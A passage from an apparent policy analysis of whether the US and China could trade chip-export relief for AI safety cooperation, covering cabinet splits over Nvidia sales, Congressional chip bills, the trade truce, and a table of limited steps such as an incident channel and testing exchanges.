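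Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach might not be enough. It would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that Beijing did not consider dangerous.

### Can Washington keep a promise?

For any trade involving chips, Beijing would have to believe that the United States would keep its side of the deal. In November 2026 it had good reasons to doubt this. Trump's cabinet was openly divided, and members of both parties in Congress wanted to limit the president's freedom to allow chip sales to China.

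#### The cabinet

The division became public through a scandal about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Some also suspected that a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and Huang has told senators he did not believe it.

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), which draws on interviews with six high-level sources, reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that the Commerce Department failed each time to carry it out promptly. On the third occasion, Bessent, Greer, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went to the Oval Office to argue for controls. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned that they would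 "start a trade war with China". Trump sided with the others, but outside the room Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". His department denied that Bessent had confronted him earlier that day. It did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November, according to *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony* (Cameron, 2026).

The same dispute produced the rule on remote access. According to its text, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, although the Commerce Department published it. McGuire took the wording as a sign that the department had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". Within hours, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would make a decision, as if the matter were still open. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook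 and Lerman, 2026) describes his remarks as softening the blow to China.

IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites a New York Times report that supporters of the rule feared Trump might withdraw it or trade it away in Shenzhen. He announced no such trade there. Mallaby's plan requires a president willing to bargain away restrictions, but Beijing could reasonably doubt the later promises of one who might give up a new restriction within days.

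A trade of chips for safety would need both Bessent, who leads the AI talks, and Lutnick, whose department issues the export licences. Bessent wants tighter controls and Lutnick is more willing to sell chips, so at least one of them would probably dislike the trade.

#### Congress

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three measures on chips: the AI Overwatch Act; the Chip Security Act, which concerns location checks; and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The House could vote on the bill within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The measures had been candidates for the bill since July, when Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

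The first of these matters most for a trade because it would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one is likely to become law in some form. If Trump signed it in late December, the ban would last until at least June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. Until then he could not offer Blackwell chips, for which Beijing might make its largest concessions. Depending on the final law, he might still be able to offer looser terms for the H200 or a higher allowance for rented compute.

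Congress could tighten the rules further if Trump used those remaining powers in a deal it disliked, much as it attached Jackson's amendment to Nixon's trade agreement. Senate Democrats have already held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published government files on licences for chip sales to China. The Senate Banking Committee will question Lutnick on 17 December.

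#### The next president

Trump leaves office in January 2029, and his successor could cancel chip relief granted through licences or department rules. In May 2025, Trump's own administration similarly rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to much of the world, two days before it was due to take effect. The change of president also meant that the Geneva talks had no second round. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but given the mood in Congress, the Senate is very unlikely to approve one that includes chips.

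The proposed small steps reduce the risk from a change of president because they leave little to cancel. An incident channel costs almost nothing and helps whoever is in office. Elmgren and Koh also propose that the governments formally recognize the channel and provide for its renewal, which might help it outlast the officials who set it up. The nearest equivalent for easing chip controls would be a short agreement that both sides could fully carry out before 2029, with each delivery depending on Chinese restraint over the previous months.

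### Taiwan, trade and copied models

Even a well-designed forum could be halted by an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. Beijing has suspended unrelated talks to punish American moves on Taiwan, as it did after Pelosi's visit. At the Shenzhen meeting where Xi called for coordination on AI safety, he also told the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump replied that his country did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua. Using civilian agencies and keeping the subject narrow might protect an AI channel a little, but Elmgren and Koh admit that no channel between the two countries is immune.

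The trade truce that the US and China reached in Busan, South Korea, expires on 10 January 2027, after the governments extended it in September from 10 November. China put its side of the extension into effect on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted to explore "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". He said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods.

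A bigger deal could help Mallaby's proposal, since negotiators can make more trades when they have more subjects to discuss. But AI safety might then get only the attention left over from tariffs and farm exports. If the truce collapsed in January, Bessent and He would have to rescue it while they were supposed to be building the incident channel.

Washington could also trade any chip relief for minerals instead of cooperation on AI safety. IANS cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies study, which found that American imports of certain rare-earth compounds and metals from China averaged 19.3 tonnes a month from November 2025 to September 2026, down from 76.8 tonnes before Beijing restricted them in April 2025. The fall of about 75 percent gives American companies a strong reason to want minerals first in return for any concession on chips. It does not prove that China broke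 a promise, because some buyers may have found other suppliers.

The dispute over distillation is closer to AI safety. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Americans argued over whether Chinese companies had trained their models on answers from American models. Xiao reports that Bessent suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Such sanctions would punish some of the companies whose restraint Washington wants.

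Xiao's remedy is mostly for both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington did the opposite in November, and the leaders met anyway. Her rule might still help the technical experts, who have less freedom than Xi or Trump to overlook such measures. But if the governments met often, either could cite the next meeting as a reason to postpone measures it disliked. A fixed calendar would limit this and make it obvious when one side cancelled.

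### Which steps need no chip relief?

None of the smaller steps requires loosening the chip controls. The table lists what each step would leave undone. One of the steps is to send notices of software flaws, which Xiao suggested as part of a communication channel.

| Step | What the governments would do | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warn each other of serious AI emergencies | Neither would have to report anything |
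| Standing forum | Agree on definitions and review past incidents | Neither would have to change its rules |
| Parallel safety work | Exchange approaches to testing | Neither could prove that the other's labs had run the tests |
| Negative list | Name cyber activities that both reject | Neither could easily prove a violation |
| Notices of software flaws | Warn each other of flaws that AI finds | Each could keep back flaws useful for spying |

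China has already agreed to the first in principle, and Bessent wants the dialogue to cover the exchange of testing practices. The forum could come next, because officials could use it to agree on what counts as an incident. They could also use it to do technical work for a later agreement, such as comparing tests of how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

These steps would not secure Mallaby's main request, a ban on publishing dangerous weights. Neither a hotline nor an exchange of testing methods gives Beijing a reason to accept a ban that would hurt its companies. Joint export controls and caps on training runs would be even less likely because they require larger concessions. Even if both governments took every step in the table, a Chinese company could still publish a model that helps criminals break into banks, unless Beijing restricts its most dangerous models for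 its own reasons.
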